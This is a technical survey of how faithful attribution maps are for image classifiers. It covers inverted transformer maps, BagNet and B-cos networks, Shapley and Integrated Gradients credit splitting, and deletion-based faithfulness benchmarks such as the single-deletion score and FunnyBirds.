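Some accurate transformers give class maps that usually score the background above the object. *The Explainability Illusion* (Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli, 2026) compares the correct class's average score over the object's tokens with its average over the background tokens. The paper calls a map aligned if the object's average is higher and inverted if the background's is. Of 25 transformer classifiers, 19 gave aligned maps for more than two thirds of images and four for less than one third. The table shows some of the 25 classifiers, with their accuracy on the same images.

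| Network | Images with an aligned map | Top-1 accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B/16, trained on ImageNet | 98.7% | 91.9% |
| ViT-B/16, trained on ImageNet with sharpness-aware minimisation | 6.4% | 92.4% |
| DeiT-B/16 | 92.2% | 95.6% |
| DeiT-S/16 | 1.4% | 90.6% |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 63.5% | 92.6% |

The two ViT-B/16 networks have the same architecture and nearly the same accuracy, but the one trained with sharpness-aware minimisation has maps that are almost always upside down. This training method looks for weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly. DeiT-S and DeiT-B, a smaller and a larger version of one design, also fall at opposite ends of the range.

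Every CLIP-type model tested was inverted. These models learn to match images with captions, so a token's score is its similarity to a phrase such as "a photo of a cat". The share of aligned maps ranged from 1.5% to 22.5%, and for a given architecture it tended to fall with more training data.

Adding register tokens, which give a transformer a separate place to store information about the whole image, does not reliably fix the maps. They raised the share of aligned maps from 75.6% to 96.8% in the largest DINOv2 model but lowered it from 63.5% to 41.1% in the second largest.

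The patch scores in these maps don't add up to the class logit. In a standard class-token transformer, the patch tokens of the last layer have no effect on the prediction, so Schaffer and colleagues used the layer before it. Those tokens affect the class token, but only through another round of attention and further nonlinear steps. DINOv2's classifier uses an average of the patch tokens alongside the class token, but Schaffer and colleagues put each patch token in the class token's place and left the average fixed, so the scores don't add up to its logit either. In DeiT-S, the average score for the correct class is −4.73 on the object and −0.57 on the background. If the logit were a true average of the patch scores, it would have to lie between these two values for a typical image, but the actual logit can take any value.

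Part of the inversion could also come from shifts common to all classes. Karjauv looks at which class has the highest logit in a cell, which a common shift cannot change. Schaffer and colleagues use only the correct class's score, so a token whose logits are all low counts against alignment even if the correct class has the highest one. They ruled out a related explanation, that the object's tokens are longer vectors, by repeating the test with a measure that ignores length, which found DeiT-S aligned in 1.3% of images. Repeating the test with the difference between the scores of the correct class and its strongest rival would rule out the shifts as well.

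### Why the loss allows either map

Schaffer and colleagues built an exactly solvable toy problem to show that inversion need not be a defect. An image is a row of $N$ numbers. One number, at a random position, comes from an object and follows a distribution set by the object's class. The rest are background noise. For each class $c$, the patch token at position $n$ carries a positive number $m_n$, proportional to how many times likelier its content is under that class than under the background. The best possible classifier sums $m_n$ over the row, takes the logarithm and adds a constant for the class.

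A single attention layer can compute the sum. It gives every token equal weight and adds $\alpha M$ to each, where $M$ is the sum of all the $m_n$ and $\alpha$ is a free parameter in the layer's weights. The class token starts with 0 for class $c$, so it ends with $\alpha M$. The classification layer divides by $\alpha$ to recover $M$, so the prediction doesn't depend on $\alpha$. It then takes the logarithm and adds the constant.

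A patch token starts with $m_n$ and ends with $m_n + \alpha M$. Dividing by $\alpha$ gives $M + m_n/\alpha$, which depends on $\alpha$. The table gives these values, before the logarithm, for a row of four patches with $m_n$ = 5 at the object and 1 at the other three.

| $\alpha$ | Class token | Object's token | Each background token | Map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8 | 13 | 9 | aligned |
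| −1 | 8 | 3 | 7 | inverted |
| 100 | 8 | 8.05 | 8.01 | nearly flat |

The logarithm keeps the order of the scores, so the maps stay aligned or inverted. The proof covers $\alpha > 0$ and $\alpha \le -1$. It concerns the average over many images, since noise can by chance look more like the object than the object does. All of these networks are optimal and have identical outputs, so any loss computed from those outputs is the same for each of them.

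The toy problem does not explain why a particular real network produces one kind of map. Its decoded tokens also have no effect on the prediction, so it is less surprising that they can vary freely. But tokens have the same freedom in the goldfinch example, where the network does average them, so pooling alone would not remove it.

Schaffer and colleagues trained small transformers on patches of signal hidden in noise, and their results suggest that chance partly determines whether maps are aligned or inverted. Classifiers tended to produce aligned maps when the background noise was strong and inverted maps when it was weak. In one setting for CLIP-type models, three training runs differed only in their random seed, yet one produced aligned maps, one inverted maps and one uninformative maps.

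Real networks that pool their tokens show hints of the same thing. Karjauv trained linear layers on pooled features from existing encoders, using everyday scenes from MS-COCO. With the first DINO transformer, the correct class scored highest in at least one cell on the object in 51.6% of images, and in at least one background cell in 90.5%. With DINOv2, the rates were 93.5% and 93.2%. The comparison is rough because the background often has more cells than the object, and because Karjauv scaled each feature vector to the same length, which makes the sum inexact.

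### SAP-ViT: additive over tokens, approximate over the image

One response is to build a transformer whose class scores are exact sums over its patch tokens, then trace each term back to the image. *SAP-ViT* (Zhang, Nejdl and Tang, 2026) does this for medical images. Its network classifies from the final patch tokens instead of the class token. It pools them with attention weights $a_i$ and applies a linear layer, so each token's contribution to each class score can be computed exactly. A penalty on the entropy of the weights, which is highest when they are all equal, pushes the network to rely on a few tokens.

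Because of token mixing, a token's large contribution may not come from the patch at its position. A second network, trained after the classifier, estimates where the token's information came from. It receives a patch's token before and after the transformer and produces a vector meant to represent the context the token has picked up. The program then scores every patch by how similar its original token is to this vector. The final map sums these scores for the few tokens with the largest weights $a_i$.

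Zhang and colleagues describe this mapping as approximate and not causal, and its details support this description. Two patches of healthy tissue may look alike even though the token drew on only one of them, so similarity is not evidence of influence. Part of the training also pulls the context vector towards the patch's own original token, which favours mapping each token back to where it started. The weights $a_i$ are the same for every class, so the final map does not use the class-specific contributions that make the prediction additive.

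SAP-ViT was more accurate than a standard transformer on all four test datasets. For example, it scored 99.3% versus 97.3% on brain scans and 87.8% versus 78.0% on breast ultrasound.

Zhang and colleagues tested the maps by adding patches to a masked image and removing them from the original, both in the order the map ranked them. Their score is the network's confidence during insertion minus its confidence during deletion, so higher is better. SAP-ViT averaged 0.216, and the best of four post-hoc methods, LIME, averaged 0.143. LIME scored higher than SAP-ViT on one of two chest X-ray collections (0.248 against 0.130), possibly because signs of pneumonia spread over larger areas than a few patches cover.

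The post-hoc methods were applied to the standard transformer, not SAP-ViT, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the networks rather than between the maps. On brain scans, SAP-ViT's deletion score was slightly worse than that of attention rollout, which traces attention weights back through the layers (0.400 against 0.371, where lower is better). Its whole lead there came from insertion. That lead may arise because the confidence of a network trained to rely on a few patches rises sooner when those patches are restored.

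Removing the entropy penalty lowered the brain-scan score from 0.333 to −0.060, and removing the pull towards the original token lowered it to 0.087. Neither variant removes the second network entirely. A comparison with a map that places each token's exact contribution at the token's own position would show whether tracing the evidence back to the image improves the map.

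## Why patch evidence cannot be resolved to pixels

Each score in a BagNet depends only on the pixels in one window. Brendel and Bethge call the resulting maps high-resolution and very precise, which is true of windows. But a BagNet-33 window contains 33 × 33 = 1,089 pixels, and the map does not divide the score among them. Dividing it would be difficult because windows overlap and the network mixes the pixels within each one. Smaller windows would help with both problems, but they reduce accuracy.

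### One score for 1,089 pixels

BagNet-33's windows start 8 pixels apart, so each interior pixel lies in four or five windows along each axis, or 16, 20 or 25 in total. About three quarters of interior pixels lie in 16 windows, and these pixels form 7 × 7 blocks in which every pixel belongs to the same 16. On a 224-pixel image, the map has 576 scores for each class, and the windows cover 47,089 pixels. Even if each window's score were a plain sum of pixel contributions, 576 scores would be too few to determine the contribution of every pixel.

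A program that lays the map over the photograph still has to colour every pixel. It can draw each score at the centre of its window, spread the score evenly over the window, or interpolate smoothly between the centres. These choices give different pixel maps from the same scores.

For example, a row of 17 pixels can be covered by windows that are 5 pixels wide and start 2 pixels apart. Suppose a window scores 5 if it contains pixel 9 and 0 otherwise, so all the evidence comes from pixel 9. Three windows contain it, covering pixels 5 to 9, 7 to 11 and 9 to 13. The table shows the values each method gives to the pixels around pixel 9.

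| Pixel | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drawn at the centres | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spread evenly | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Linear interpolation | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |

The one decisive pixel produces marks at least as wide as a window, extending over 5 pixels in the first row, 9 in the second and 7 in the third. In BagNet-33, the centres of the affected windows would extend over 25 or 33 pixels both horizontally and vertically, and spreading each score evenly over its window would widen the marked area to 57 or 65 pixels. Interpolation also doubles the total, from 15 for the three window scores to 30 for the values in its row.

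The blob is centred on the right pixel here, but it won't always be. Suppose pixels 7 and 11 each add 5 to every window that contains them, and pixel 9 adds nothing. The window covering pixels 7 to 11 scores 10, so the first and third methods put the peak at its centre, pixel 9. Spreading the scores evenly makes pixel 9 exactly as bright as pixels 7 and 11.

Spreading each window's score evenly over its pixels also creates patterns that are not in the scores. If all 576 windows had the same score, the map would be at least 16 times brighter in the interior than in the top left corner, whose pixels lie in only one window. Every eighth row and column would be 25% brighter than its neighbours, forming a faint grid. Dividing each pixel's value by the number of windows that contain it removes these patterns, but then the pixel values no longer add up to the total of the window scores.

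A more careful method draws a blurred spot for each window. In *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification*, Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2020) trained a network to detect anomalies such as manufacturing defects. Its anomaly score is the sum of a coarse grid of positive values, each computed from a limited receptive field. To get a full-size heatmap, they place a bell-shaped (Gaussian) spot at the centre of each receptive field and scale it by the corresponding value. They chose this shape because a pixel's influence on a unit tends to fall off this way with distance from the centre of the unit's receptive field.

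The Gaussian is a reasonable guess about average influence, but it uses no information about where the evidence lies in a particular image. In the example, the decisive pixel is at the right-hand edge of the window covering pixels 5 to 9, but a Gaussian would give most of that window's score to pixel 7. Liznerski and colleagues say that users can choose the Gaussian's width empirically. A narrower one makes the map look sharper without adding information. *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) uses the same kind of Gaussian to enlarge a 14 × 14 class activation map to 224 × 224 pixels, and explains that the aim is to link grid cells to pixels, not to increase resolution.

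Overlap also makes it harder to say how much a region contributes to the image's logit. Suppose a flamingo's beak exactly fills one interior window. Painting over the beak changes that window's score, but it can also change the scores of the 80 other windows that overlap it, so the total effect on the logit may differ from the window's own contribution.

### Pixels that count only together

Even without overlapping windows, there is no unique way to divide a window's score among its pixels. This is the case when BagNet-33 processes a single 33 by 33 pixel image, which contains only one window.

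Suppose a window's evidence is $a \times b$, where $a$ is 1 if one pixel has the right colour and 0 otherwise, and $b$ is defined the same way for another pixel. If both are 1, the evidence is 1. This is an "and", like the fish and the hand, so deleting either pixel lowers the evidence to 0. Each deletion effect is therefore 1, and the two add up to 2, which is twice the window's evidence.

Now suppose that either pixel is enough, so the evidence is $a + b - ab$. When both are 1, the evidence is again 1, but deleting only one pixel doesn't change it, so neither pixel appears to matter.

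Shapley values, which come from game theory, always add up to the change in output from a chosen baseline. To compute them, we start from the baseline, here with both pixels at 0, and add the pixels one at a time. A pixel's Shapley value is the average change it makes over all possible orders. The second pixel added makes a change of 1 in the "and" case, and the first does in the "or" case. Each pixel comes first in half of the orders, so both pixels get one half in both cases.

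| Measure | "a and b": each pixel | Sum | "a or b": each pixel | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drop when only this pixel is deleted | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gain when only this pixel is present | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

Only the Shapley values add up to the evidence, but they are the same for two windows that behave very differently. A user who saw a Shapley value of one half for each pixel would not know whether removing one pixel destroys the evidence or leaves it intact.

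Whether an equal split is fair depends on the baseline. In both formulas, $a$ and $b$ can swap places without changing the result, so a rule that treats them alike and preserves the total has to give each half. But suppose a window responds to an edge, with a black pixel on the left and a white one on the right. If brightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for white, the evidence is $(1 - u)v$, where $u$ is the left pixel's brightness and $v$ is the right's. Starting from a black image, the left pixel is already correct, so the right pixel gets all the credit. Starting from a white image, the left pixel gets it all. Starting from a mid-grey image, they share it equally. Integrated Gradients gives the same three answers. Each of these baselines is a sensible choice, and nothing in the network determines which one to use.

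The network therefore determines the window's total, but dividing that total among the pixels requires choosing a convention. We can measure the exact effect of a particular change, such as turning one pixel grey, by running the BagNet again and seeing how far the logit moves. However, the effects measured for different pixels need not add up to the window's total.

### What smaller windows cost

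With smaller windows, each window's evidence has to be divided among fewer pixels. A BagNet-9 window contains 81 pixels, compared with 1,089 for BagNet-33, and about three quarters of the pixels the model covers lie in only one window. But in the retrained versions, BagNet-9's top-1 accuracy on ImageNet is 19 points lower than BagNet-33's, and it cannot distinguish the edge of a beak from the edge of a fork if the rest of the shape lies outside the window.

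If each window were a single pixel, the pixel map would be exact. The network would score each pixel's colour separately and average the scores, so it could use only the proportions of colours in the photograph. Photographs of a zebra and a chessboard would get identical logits if they had the same proportions of each colour.

Placing the windows closer together gives a finer grid without this loss of accuracy. Running BagNet-33 on 64 copies of the image, each shifted by a different combination of zero to seven pixels horizontally and vertically, would give a score for each of the 192 × 192 possible window positions. The map would look much sharper, but each value would still be the score for a whole window of 1,089 pixels.

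These extra scores would overcome much of the overlap problem if the network did not mix pixels. In a single row, moving a window one pixel to the right drops one pixel and adds another. If the score were a plain sum of pixel contributions that didn't depend on position in the window, subtracting one neighbouring score from the other would give the difference between those two pixels' contributions. In a BagNet, the move also changes how the remaining pixels combine, so subtracting the scores doesn't isolate the effect of the two pixels.

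### Dividing a window's score after training

Users who want pixel detail from an existing BagNet can apply a post-hoc method to each window's logit. Integrated Gradients fits well because its attributions for the image's logit are the average of those for the windows, and a pixel gets nothing from windows that do not contain it. If a window's logit is 12 and the logit of a black baseline window is 4, the method divides the difference of 8 among the pixels, apart from small numerical errors, and assigns the remaining 4 to no pixel. The attributions depend on the choice of baseline, as the edge example showed.

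Relevance propagation, the family of methods that includes ε-LRP, has several rules for dividing a unit's score among its inputs. Suppose a unit adds two inputs that contribute 3 and −1, and its output of 2 must be divided between them. Three of the rules give different pairs of values, each adding up to 2. One gives the inputs 3 and −1. Another counts only positive contributions and gives them 2 and 0. A third doubles the positive input's share to 4 and offsets the excess by giving the negative input −2.

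*Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (Gibaru and Nyiri, 2026) derives several of these rules from one optimisation problem. The rules must all preserve the total, but they follow different reference flows. On VGG-16, the tested rules preserved the output up to rounding error, but their maps differed in sign, in how much of the score they left to the network's constants, and in how much they depended on the class. A perturbation with a standard deviation of 0.00001 changed one rule's map by 1.5% and the others by at most 0.11%.

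Maps that disagree can all preserve the total, so preserving it is not enough to determine which map is faithful. Gibaru and Nyiri draw a related distinction between relevance propagation, which describes how the network's output is shared among the inputs, and gradients, which describe how the output would respond to a small change in them.

### B-cos networks

Instead of dividing a score after training, one can build a network whose own calculation provides a division. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, replaced the weighted sum in each unit of a network with

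$$\text{B-cos}(x; w) = \hat{w}^T x \times |\cos(x, \hat{w})|^{B-1}$$

Here $x$ is the unit's input, $\hat{w}$ is its list of weights scaled to length 1, and $\cos(x, \hat{w})$ is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. $B$ sets how strongly the unit suppresses inputs that do not match its weights. With $B = 1$, the unit computes an ordinary weighted sum.

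Take $B = 2$ and the input (3, 4), which has length 5. Weights of (0.6, 0.8) point in the same direction, so the output is 5. Weights of (1, 0) give a weighted sum of 3 and a cosine of 0.6, so the output is 1.8. This equals an ordinary weighted sum with the smaller weights (0.6, 0). Once the input is known, each layer thus amounts to multiplication by a matrix, and multiplying the matrices of all layers gives one matrix for the whole network:

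$$f(x) = W(x)\,x$$

A pixel's contribution to a class is the sum, over its colour channels, of each channel's value multiplied by the corresponding weight in $W(x)$. In the ordinary RGB encoding, a black pixel is all zeros and could never contribute. Böhle and colleagues therefore give each pixel six channels: red, green, blue, and 1 minus each of them.

Ordinary networks that replace negative values with zero also amount to one matrix for each image, apart from their constants. Böhle and colleagues point out that these matrices are exact summaries too, but people find them hard to interpret, and they do poorly in tests. The difference comes from training. A B-cos unit reaches its largest possible output only when its weights point in the same direction as its input, so training for high scores on the correct class pulls the weights towards patterns that occur in the images. On CIFAR-10,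 a collection of small photographs, raising $B$ from 1.25 to 2.5 made the maps locate objects much better but lowered accuracy from 93.8% to 92.4%.

In *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023), Böhle, Singh and colleagues tested larger networks with the grid pointing game. They placed nine photographs of different classes in a 3 × 3 grid and measured the share of each class's positive attribution that fell on the photograph of that class. A uniform map would score 11%. For transformers they used 2 × 2 grids, on which a uniform map would score 25%. The table's figures are percentages, and IG stands for Integrated Gradients.

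| Network | ImageNet top-1, ordinary version | ImageNet top-1, B-cos version | Grid score, B-cos map | Grid score, IG on the B-cos version | Grid score, IG on the ordinary version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 75.9 | 90.2 | 57.5 | 26.9 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4 | 73.6 | 92.1 | 50.9 | 23.0 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 82.5 | 77.5 | 69.6 | 31.9 | 23.1 |
| ViT-B | 75.3 | 74.4 | 74.6 | 55.2 | 42.1 |
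| ViT-B with four convolutional layers in front | 76.8 | 77.1 | 86.5 | 57.9 | 42.0 |

The B-cos ResNet-50 is as accurate as the ordinary one and much more accurate than BagNet-33. The B-cos ConvNeXt-Tiny loses five points of accuracy, though Böhle and colleagues note that its training recipe had been tuned for the ordinary version. They reported in 2022 that the extra calculations increased training and running time by up to 60%.

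The grid scores show that the maps pick out the right photograph. But each cell of the grid is a whole photograph, and the researchers blurred all maps except Grad-CAM's with a 15 × 15 pixel kernel before scoring, so a score of 90% is no evidence that individual pixels have the right values. The B-cos maps of ResNets also contain a grid pattern, which Böhle and colleagues attribute to how these networks downsample their feature maps.

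The designers had to remove all additive constants to make the sum exact. When they kept the constants in small CIFAR-10 networks with batch normalisation, the constants accounted for most of the difference between the two leading classes, and no pixel map would have shown their contribution. The sum is still not fully exact for the transformers, because they add a learned position code to each image token, and part of the output comes from these codes instead of the pixels.

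Some networks learned a substitute for the missing constants. In a B-cos ResNet-18, the image border made large positive contributions to every class. The maps showed these contributions accurately, but this meant they highlighted the border of every photograph. When Böhle and colleagues subtracted the average over all classes, the border disappeared from the maps, as expected if it shifted all classes equally. Changing the training targets for the incorrect classes moved the evidence to the objects.

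B-cos maps divide the evidence using the weights that the network applied to the image, so the division is not arbitrary. But those weights depend on the pixels, so a pixel's contribution is not the same as the effect of removing it. In the unit with input (3, 4) and weights (0.6, 0.8), the contributions are 1.8 and 3.2, which add up to the output of 5. Setting the second input to 0 lowers the weighted sum to 1.8 and the cosine to 0.6, so the output falls to 1.08. This is a drop of 3.92, although the second input's contribution was 3.2. Removing only the first input causes a drop of 2.44, so the two drops add up to 6.36, which is more than the output of 5.

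The form $W(x)\,x$ does not determine how to divide credit between the two pixels in the "and" example either. The product $ab$ can be written as $b \cdot a + 0 \cdot b$, which gives all the credit to the first pixel, as $0 \cdot a + a \cdot b$, which gives all the credit to the second, or as $\frac{b}{2} \cdot a + \frac{a}{2} \cdot b$, which splits the credit equally. Each is an exact weighted sum with weights that depend on the input. The layers of a B-cos network determine which form it uses, and a different network with the same outputs could use another.

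B-cos networks built on standard architectures also lack the BagNet's guarantee that pixels outside a window cannot affect its evidence. A pixel's weight can depend on anything in the receptive fields of the units it feeds into, so changing the background may change the contribution of an unchanged beak. A BagNet built from B-cos layers would keep the windows independent and divide each window's evidence among its pixels, but that division would still have the limits just described.

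### Exact pixel sums in quadratic classifiers

If a classifier never multiplies more than two inputs together, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients agree and have a simple formula. Tongloy and Jomtarak (2026), in *Seeing Why*, used this to explain image classifiers made of lenses or quantum circuits. The classifier turns a picture into a list of numbers called amplitudes, applies a linear operation to them, and measures squared magnitudes, which give the class probabilities. If $P$ is the measured probability of a class and $b$ is the share it would get from an input without information, about 10% with ten classes, then

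$$P - b = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_x \sum_y a(x)\, M_{xy}\, a(y)$$

where $a(x)$ is the amplitude at position $x$, $M_{xy}$ is a fixed number for each pair of positions and each class, and $Z$ is the amount of light that reaches the detector. The evidence for one amplitude is the part of the sum that starts with it, $e(x) = a(x) \sum_y M_{xy}\, a(y) / Z$. Adding up the evidence gives $P - b$ exactly. This splits each product of two amplitudes equally, so in the "and" example each pixel again gets one half.

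In deeper networks, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can disagree because products of higher degree appear. For $a^2 b$ with both inputs at 1 and a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives $a$ two thirds and $b$ one third, in proportion to their exponents, while Shapley values give them one half each. Both methods split the cross terms of a quadratic form equally, but that split still depends on a baseline of zero and on holding $Z$ fixed.

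Tongloy and Jomtarak state that an exact sum is not the only possible decomposition and does not prove a cause in the scene. They tested separately whether the maps ranked pixels well. On 300 pictures from ten classes, they removed the 5% of pixels with the most evidence for the true class by setting them to the picture's average colour. Their optical model's accuracy fell from 73.0% to 8.7%. Removing the pixels with the most light left it at 55.0%, so the maps identify pixels that matter to the model.

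But accuracy fell to 9.3% when pixels were ranked by deleting each one separately, and to 9.0% when they were ranked by gradient times input. Neither measure's scores sum to $P - b$. Gradient times input is exactly twice the evidence when $Z$ is fixed, so it gives nearly the same ranking but the wrong total. The correct total is therefore neither necessary for ranking pixels well nor enough to make relevance maps agree.

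The sum is also exact only for amplitudes, not for the original pixels. Before classification, a program subtracts each picture's average colour and rescales the result, so changing one pixel changes amplitudes all over the picture. The average colours go into separate amplitudes that don't correspond to any pixel, and the displayed pixel maps omit these amplitudes. In the optical model, the omitted part was larger than $P - b$ in 26% of pictures.

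In simulation, the optical model averaged 72.3% accuracy on colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, compared with 85.4% for a small convolutional network with five times as many parameters. Replacing the lenses with an unrestricted linear operation of about a million parameters raised accuracy only to 75.7%. Most of the gap may therefore come from the quadratic form and the way the picture is fed into it, although that many parameters trained on 2,644 pictures could also have overfitted.

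## How faithful the maps are when tested

Deletion tests measure whether a map highlights the parts of an image that the classifier used. The usual version removes pixels in order of attribution, highest first, and records the probability of the predicted class after each step. If the map is faithful, the probability falls early and the area under its curve is small. An insertion test starts from a blurred image and restores pixels in the same order, so a faithful map should give a large area.

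Both tests are still in common use. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition* (2026) applied them to Grad-CAM maps on 200 test images. Deleting pixels in Grad-CAM's order gave an area of 0.081, compared with 0.211 for a random order. Restoring them gave 0.888, compared with 0.605.

The main flaw of deletion tests is that an image with a blank region is unlike anything in the network's training set. If the class probability falls, the network may have lost evidence, or it may handle unfamiliar images badly. The earlier experiment that masked 8-pixel patches chosen from BagNet maps has the same flaw, because VGG-16 and the other tested networks had not trained on masked images either.

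In their 2024 benchmark, Hesse and colleagues divided each ImageNet photograph into 16 squares and blanked the one whose removal did the most harm. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 41.9%. After further training on images with blanked squares, it fell only from 76.9% to 54.0%. The drop was about a third smaller, probably because blank squares were no longer unfamiliar.

An older remedy is to retrain the network after each round of deletions. This produces a different network for every map tested, so the maps no longer explain the same network. The shape of the deleted area can also reveal the class. If a map traces a bird closely, deleting the marked pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole, which a retrained network can learn to recognise.

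### Deleting one square at a time

Hesse and colleagues designed the in-domain single-deletion score to avoid these problems. They first fine-tune the network on training images, half of which have one randomly placed square blanked out. Because the square is placed at random, its position carries no information about the class, and one fine-tuned network can be used to test any number of maps.

The test then blanks each of the 16 squares in turn and records how far the logit of the correct class falls. It also adds up the map's values within each square. The score for one image is the Spearman rank correlation between the two lists, which without ties is

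$$r = 1 - \frac{6\sum_m D_m^2}{P(P^2 - 1)}$$

Here $P$ is the number of squares and $D_m$ is the difference between square $m$'s rank by attribution and its rank by drop in logit. With 16 squares, the formula becomes $r = 1 - \sum_m D_m^2/680$. The final score is the average of $r$ over the ImageNet validation images. It is 1 if the two orders always agree and about 0 if they are unrelated.

The last column of the table converts each score into the root-mean-square difference in rank.

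| Map | Network | Score | Difference in rank, out of 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BagNet's own map | BagNet-33 | 0.797 | 2.9 |
| B-cos network's own map | B-cos ResNet-50 | 0.314 | 5.4 |
| Integrated Gradients, random baseline | ResNet-50 | 0.255 | 5.6 |
| Grad-CAM | ResNet-50 | 0.236 | 5.7 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | ResNet-50 | 0.196 | 5.8 |
| Gradient saliency | ResNet-50 | 0.127 | 6.1 |
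| Random order | any | 0 | 6.5 |

BagNet-33 does far better than the others. Integrated Gradients with a random baseline, the best of the methods that work on any network, does only slightly better than a random order. The B-cos network, whose own calculation divides the score among the pixels, performs much closer to the post-hoc methods than to BagNet-33.

BagNet-33's lead over Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 probably comes mostly from its small windows, though its finer grid and negative values may also help. A map that adds up exactly to the logit is evidently not enough, because ResNet-50 has one too, and Grad-CAM, which matches that map's pattern apart from the negative values, scores only 0.236.

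The test also suits BagNets because single-deletion tests, as Hesse and colleagues acknowledge, assume a simplified model that processes each region independently. This is nearly true of BagNet-33, whereas ResNet-50 can combine evidence from distant squares. The table therefore compares networks as well as maps. Running Integrated Gradients on BagNet-33 would show how much of the lead comes from having a network that is easy to explain.

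Fine-tuning also affects which post-hoc method ranks first. Without it, Grad-CAM scored 0.342 on the same test and Integrated Gradients with a random baseline scored 0.261, but fine-tuning reversed their order. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) likewise concluded that different quality measures seem to capture different properties of a map, and that results on one dataset may not hold on another.

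### Why an exact map scores less than 1

BagNet-33's map shows exactly what each window adds to the logit, yet its score is 0.797. The window layout explains how this can happen. The counts below come from that layout, not from the benchmark.

On a 224-pixel image, each of the 16 squares is 56 pixels wide. The windows are 33 pixels wide and start 8 pixels apart. Along one row, 11 windows overlap an interior square, but only 3 fit entirely inside it. Blanking the square therefore changes up to 11 × 11 = 121 windows and fully covers 3 × 3 = 9 of them. A corner square overlaps 49 windows and fully contains 9. Of the 576 windows in total, 432 cross a border between squares.

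Suppose a fish's eye lies across the border between two squares, and one window scores 10 only if the whole eye is visible. Blanking either square removes the full 10, but the map divides that 10 between the two squares, giving each 5 if the split is even. A third square, with evidence worth 8 entirely inside it, then ranks above the other two on the map but below them in the deletion test.

Blanked windows also still return scores, which need not be zero. Suppose that each window's score is a plain sum with an equal share from every pixel, and that a fully blanked window scores 2. If partial overlaps count as fractions, an interior square holds the equivalent of 49 windows and the top left square about 29, so blanking them adds back 98 and 59 points. If the map's values add up to 100 in the interior square and 70 in the corner square, the interior square ranks first on the map, but blanking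 it lowers the total score by only 2, compared with 11 for the corner square.

Fine-tuning probably makes this effect small, because blank windows appear in images of every class and so carry no information about the label. But their scores need not be exactly zero, and the edge of the hole can affect the scores of the many partly blank windows.

The 0.797 score also depends on how the 576 window scores are turned into a pixel map, which Hesse and colleagues do not specify. Drawing each window's score at its centre puts 25 scores in the top left square. Spreading each score evenly over its window gives that square the equivalent of 29, and stretching the 24 × 24 grid over the whole image gives it 36. With squares this large, the choice of method is unlikely to erase BagNet-33's lead, but it could change the score.

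Blanking the same 16 squares and using the resulting drops in the logit as the map would give a perfect score for any network, because the map would consist of the test's own measurements. It would contain no detail finer than 56 pixels.

Faithfulness therefore has to be defined for a particular kind of change. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a paper on text models, calls an attribution faithful for a given set of interventions if it predicts their effects within a stated tolerance and the model's training covered the altered inputs. Fine-tuning on blanked squares is meant to meet the second condition. The rank correlation checks a weaker form of the first, since it compares the order of the effects but not their size.

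BagNet-33's map predicts exactly what happens if a single window's logit changes. But the windows overlap, so editing the photograph normally can't change one interior window without changing others.

### What the benchmark leaves out

Hesse and colleagues point out that the test does not assess the map within each square. Two maps with the same 16 sums get the same score, even if one marks a beak precisely and the other spreads the same amount over the sky beside it.

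Using more squares does not solve this. With 64 squares, most methods scored between 0 and 0.06, too low to tell them apart well, although their order was still similar to that with 16. Each square is then 28 pixels wide, so a BagNet-33 window does not fit inside it.

The tested BagNet-33 had also been fine-tuned, so its score of 0.797 applies to a somewhat different network from the released one. Hesse and colleagues checked that fine-tuning left ResNet-50 and VGG-16 largely unchanged. For ResNet-50, it changed the probability of the correct class by 0.049 on average, compared with an average difference of 0.133 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16. They did not report the same check for BagNet-33, whose accuracy on ordinary images changed more than that of any other network they tested.

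Brendel and Bethge proposed using BagNets to test other attribution methods, because a BagNet's correct attributions are known. This works for whole windows but not for the pixels within them, although a BagNet can still expose some pixel-level errors. For example, none of BagNet-33's windows cover the last seven columns of a 224-pixel image, so any credit a method gives those columns is wrong.

### Removing a beak instead of a square

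Before the ImageNet benchmark, *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) tested maps by removing whole body parts. Its 50,500 rendered images show 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. To remove a beak, the program renders the same scene without it, which leaves no hole in the image. Half of the training images had randomly chosen parts missing, so the networks were trained on incomplete birds too.

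For each bird, the single-deletion test removes one part at a time and compares the drop in the logit with the sum of the map's values inside that part's outline. The published score is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the table converts it back to a rank correlation so that it can be shown alongside the ImageNet results.

| Map | 16 squares, ImageNet | 5 body parts, FunnyBirds |
| --- | --- | --- |
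| BagNet-33 | 0.797 | 0.52 |
| B-cos ResNet-50 | 0.314 | 0.38 |
| Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50, zero baseline | 0.196 | 0.18 |
| RISE on ResNet-50 | 0.131 | 0.12 |
| Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 | 0.236 | 0.10 |

(RISE covers random parts of the image many times and gives credit to the parts that were visible when the score was high.)

BagNet-33 leads in both columns, but its correlation is much lower for body parts. Window size is a likely reason. The bird parts are fairly small, and a 33-pixel window centred on an eye may also contain the beak, so the map's value at the eye can include evidence from both. There are also only five parts, so just swapping the first and third ranks lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.6.

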